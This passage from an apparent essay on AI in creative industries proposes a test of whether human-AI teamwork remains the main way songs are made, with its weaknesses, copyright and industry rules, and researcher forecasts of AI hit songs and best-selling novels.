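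New labels may help a little. The record-industry bodies RIAA and IFPI propose to mark tracks as "AI-generated" or "AI-assisted", which would give mixed work its own category. But artists, record companies and distributors would apply the labels voluntarily, and some have good reason not to. In the 2026 survey that Ipsos conducted for Deezer, 54% of people said it would be unacceptable for their favourite artist to create a full track with little human involvement. Only 45% said it was acceptable even to use AI to produce, mix or master a track.

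### A proposed test

No standard test exists for whether teamwork has lost its lead. The following is a proposal, using pop songs as the example.

1. Fix the medium, the measure and the period. This could be the share of genuine listening time, in the United States, that goes to pop songs released in 2028.
2. Draw a random sample of songs and record who made each of the five decisions, from setting the goal to releasing the song. The evidence would be generator logs, saved drafts and project files, with interviews to fill the gaps. The songs can then be sorted into human-alone work, teamwork and AI-alone work, and weighted by listening time.
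3. For the songs made by teams, produce a second version without the human part. An AI system gets the original short request and makes every later decision, including which draft to release. Listeners then compare the two versions without knowing which is which.
4. Estimate how often listeners prefer the team's version, with a margin of error, and check whether the human contribution still has a positive effect.
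5. Repeat the measurement with new songs and current models, and accept a change only if it lasts for, say, three years in a row.

What the comparison measures depends on the AI version's budget. If both versions get the same number of drafts, it measures the value of the person's decisions. If both get the same amount of money, the AI can spend the songwriter's fee on thousands more drafts. The equal-cost comparison is more relevant to what a record company would do, while the equal-draft comparison better explains why. Researchers could also hand the person's decisions to the AI one kind at a time. If the songs got worse when the AI took over only the evaluation, but not when it took over only the planning, the human advantage would lie in evaluation.

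Step 4 needs many comparisons, because failing to find a difference isn't the same as showing that there is none. With 100 independent comparisons, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so a real preference of 55% for the team's songs could easily go unnoticed. With 2,500, it is about two points. One reasonable rule would be to conclude that the human part no longer matters once the whole confidence interval for the preference for the team's songs is below 53%. The comparisons would have to use many different songs, because we would learn little about music in general from 2,500 opinions of the same ten songs.

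Steps 2 and 4 can give different answers. The main mode is by definition the one with the largest share, so step 2 alone determines whether teamwork has lost its lead. Step 4 helps explain the result and predict whether it will last.

| | People still improve the work | People no longer improve the work |
|---|---|---|
| Teamwork has the largest share | Teams lead because they make better work | Law, habit or a liking for human artists keeps people involved |
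| AI-alone work has the largest share | AI leads because it is cheap and plentiful | AI leads and needs no help |

Work made by humans alone could also have the largest share, as it may still have in parts of literature. Teamwork would then not be the main mode, but AI wouldn't have displaced it.

### Weaknesses of the test

The easiest way to fool the test is token approval. A company could have an employee click "publish" on 500 songs a day, and the records would show a person making the final decision each time. Researchers could count only human decisions that changed the result, such as rejecting a song or asking for a new chorus. But a company could get around this by ordering the employee to reject a tenth of the songs at random.

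Picking famous songs for the comparison would bias it toward the teams. A hit has already succeeded, partly by luck, while its AI version gets one fresh attempt. To avoid this, researchers would need to enrol projects before anyone knew how they would turn out. They would also have to make sure the finished song wasn't in the AI model's training data.

Tastes also change, sometimes within months. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports data from the research company Luminate showing that interest in AI music declined between May and November, mainly because some people who had felt positive about it turned negative. In the Ipsos survey, 37% of Americans considered AI a valuable tool for musicians in 2026, down 17 percentage points in a year. Removing the label from a song reduces much of this attitude's effect, but listeners may also tire of a sound they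 associate with AI. Teams would then win more comparisons without having improved. The three-year rule reduces this problem, but a fashion can last three years.

A blind comparison also hides who made the work, which matters to many people. A song about a singer's divorce may matter to fans because the divorce happened, and an AI version could match every note without meaning the same thing to them. Someone who thinks the author's life is part of the work will reject step 3. They could still use step 2, which measures what people choose to listen to, given what they know about who made it.

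The test would also be expensive, and it would depend on artists agreeing to open their files. Those who hide their use of AI are the least likely to agree, so a sample of volunteers would probably be misleading. Record companies or companies that make music generators could supply logs in bulk, but they have commercial reasons to prefer one answer.

### Rules that keep people involved

In the United States, copyright gives companies a reason to include people even if the work would be just as good without them. In the leading case, computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". According to Sterne Kessler's *IP Hot Topic Cert Denied but One Thing Is Cert ain*, he described it as "Created autonomously by machine", listed his Creativity Machine as the sole author, and named himself only as the owner. The Copyright Office refused, and a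 federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in March 2025, holding that a human being must be the author of a work in the first instance.

On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). That ended the case but was not a ruling on its merits, and the court could still take up human authorship in a later case (Morgan Lewis, 2026, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted*). Because Thaler claimed no creative part for himself, the case also leaves open how much a person must contribute to a work made partly by AI.

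The Copyright Office addressed mixed works in a January 2025 report. It concluded that people can own what they contribute, such as lyrics they wrote, changes they made to an AI picture, or a creative arrangement of AI-generated parts. But it also concluded that, with the technology then available, prompts alone don't give a person enough control over the result to make them its author, even if they rewrite the prompt many times and choose the output they like best.

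The legal line for copyright therefore differs from the line between teamwork and AI-alone work. Someone who spends a week choosing among 500 AI-generated pictures has made decisions that change the result, yet may own no copyright in the one they choose. American rules give companies a reason to have people write or edit, but much less reason to have them evaluate. This incentive is strongest for a film or a novel, which can earn money for decades if nobody else may copy it. It hardly affects someone who uploads thousands of songs and hopes for a few streams from each.

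Copyright rules differ in other countries. British law has protected computer-generated works without a human author since 1988. It treats the person who made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author, and protects the work for 50 years. In late 2024 the British government consulted on removing this provision. In China, the Beijing Internet Court ruled in 2023 that a man owned the copyright in a picture he had made with Stable Diffusion, because his choice of prompts and settings reflected his own intellectual effort. A company under either approach has less need to add a human editor just to secure its rights.

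Unions and prizes add their own rules on AI. Under the Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract with the film and television studios, AI can't be credited as a writer, and AI-generated text doesn't count as source material that would reduce a writer's credit or pay. A studio can still start from an AI draft, but it must tell the writer and pay them as usual, which removes much of the saving. The Grammy Awards have accepted only human creators since 2023, and the human contribution to an entry must be meaningful. The organisers of the Oscars said in April 2025 that using AI would neither help nor harm a film's chances, but that voters should consider how central a human was to the creative authorship.

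Music services have gone further than the awards. Bandcamp has banned AI-generated music, and Deezer plans to delete fully AI-generated tracks that fraudsters have used or that nobody has played for six months. Belfiore (2026), in *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*, reports that Billboard uses Deezer's detector for its charts. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 60% of streaming users wanted fully AI-generated tracks kept out of the major charts.

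These rules can keep teamwork's share high after its quality advantage has gone, which is the top-right case in the table. They also encourage token approval and secrecy, because a small human contribution may be enough to get a copyright, a royalty or a prize. The measured shares can therefore change even when the way people work does not. For example, if Deezer deletes ten million unplayed AI songs, the AI share of its catalogue will fall.

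### Forecasts of a hit song and a best-selling novel

AI Impacts, a research organisation, has surveyed AI researchers about creative milestones since 2016. The table shows when researchers in each survey thought there would be an even chance of each milestone being feasible. Its data come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). *Forecasting AI Progress* reports a 2019 survey by another team, which contacted many of the same people.

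| Survey | Song that passes as a particular artist's | Song good enough for the US Top 40 | Story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About 2027 | About 2027 | About 2049 |
| 2019 | – | Earlier than in 2016 | 2034 |
| 2023 | By 2028 | By about 2033 | By about 2033 |

The best-seller forecast moved at least 15 years earlier between 2016 and 2019. The original 2016 table gives 33 years, or about 2049, but the report on the 2019 survey gives the 2016 forecast as 2059, which makes the shift 25 years. Only 27 people answered that question in 2016, while each task received about 250 estimates in 2023. The last two dates for 2023 are upper limits, because neither milestone was among the tasks that researchers expected to take more than ten years.

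Those dates are for something much easier than AI becoming the main source of songs or novels. In the 2023 survey, a task counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to", so nobody has to release the song or get it onto the chart.

The wording of the milestones also leaves room for human help. For the Top 40 milestone, the system must output a complete audio file, which rules out a person singing the melody. But a person could write the lyrics, generate 1,000 versions and pick the best. The best-seller milestone requires only that the AI write a novel or story good enough to be a best-seller, so an editor could supply the plot and choose among the drafts. Several non-creative tasks in the same survey are stricter. For example, the AI must build a payment website "without more input from humans", a condition that none of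 the creative milestones includes.

Actual chart success would be weak evidence too. In November 2025 "Walk My Walk", by the AI act Breaking Rust, reached number one on Billboard's chart of country downloads, where about 3,000 sales can be enough. A novel could become a best-seller because of a famous name on the cover or curiosity about the first AI best-seller. Even a real hit that AI made entirely alone would show only that this is possible. It would be one song among the many that chart each year, so we still wouldn't know how common such hits are.

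In 2016, surveyed researchers predicted that AI would take nearly ten years to write a high-school history essay that earned a good grade, but chatbots were doing so within about seven. This gives some reason to expect the milestones early, but it is weak evidence about best-sellers because a novel is far longer than a school essay.

Small changes in a question can move these forecasts by decades. In the newest AI Impacts survey, from December 2024, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they put the automation of every occupation at 2098. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) notes that the researchers who ran the survey can't fully explain the gap. The 2023 version of both questions also excluded work in which being human is an advantage in itself, which could include a good deal of art.

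A forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute shows another way to misread such numbers. Its expert panel considered three scenarios for 2030, and the one with rapid progress, which included AI writing novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, was given a figure of 23%. According to the corrected wording in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), such figures are the share of panellists that the average expert expects to pick that scenario as the closest to reality, not the probability that it will happen. The comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that readers found the problem with the original wording and the institute revised its report. Even a probability for this scenario wouldn't be a forecast about novels alone, because the scenario also included AI developing new cures for cancer.

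A forecasting question about the main way creative work is made would have to be much more specific. One version might be, "In each year from 2029 to 2031, will songs made by AI alone get a larger share of genuine listening to that year's new releases than songs made by human-AI teams, with songs classified by an audit of who made the decisions?" A second question could be whether listeners who don't know how the songs were made still prefer the teams' songs to AI versions made for the same cost. Forecasters could reasonably answer the two very differently, because cheap AI songs might get most of the listening while the best teams still make better songs.
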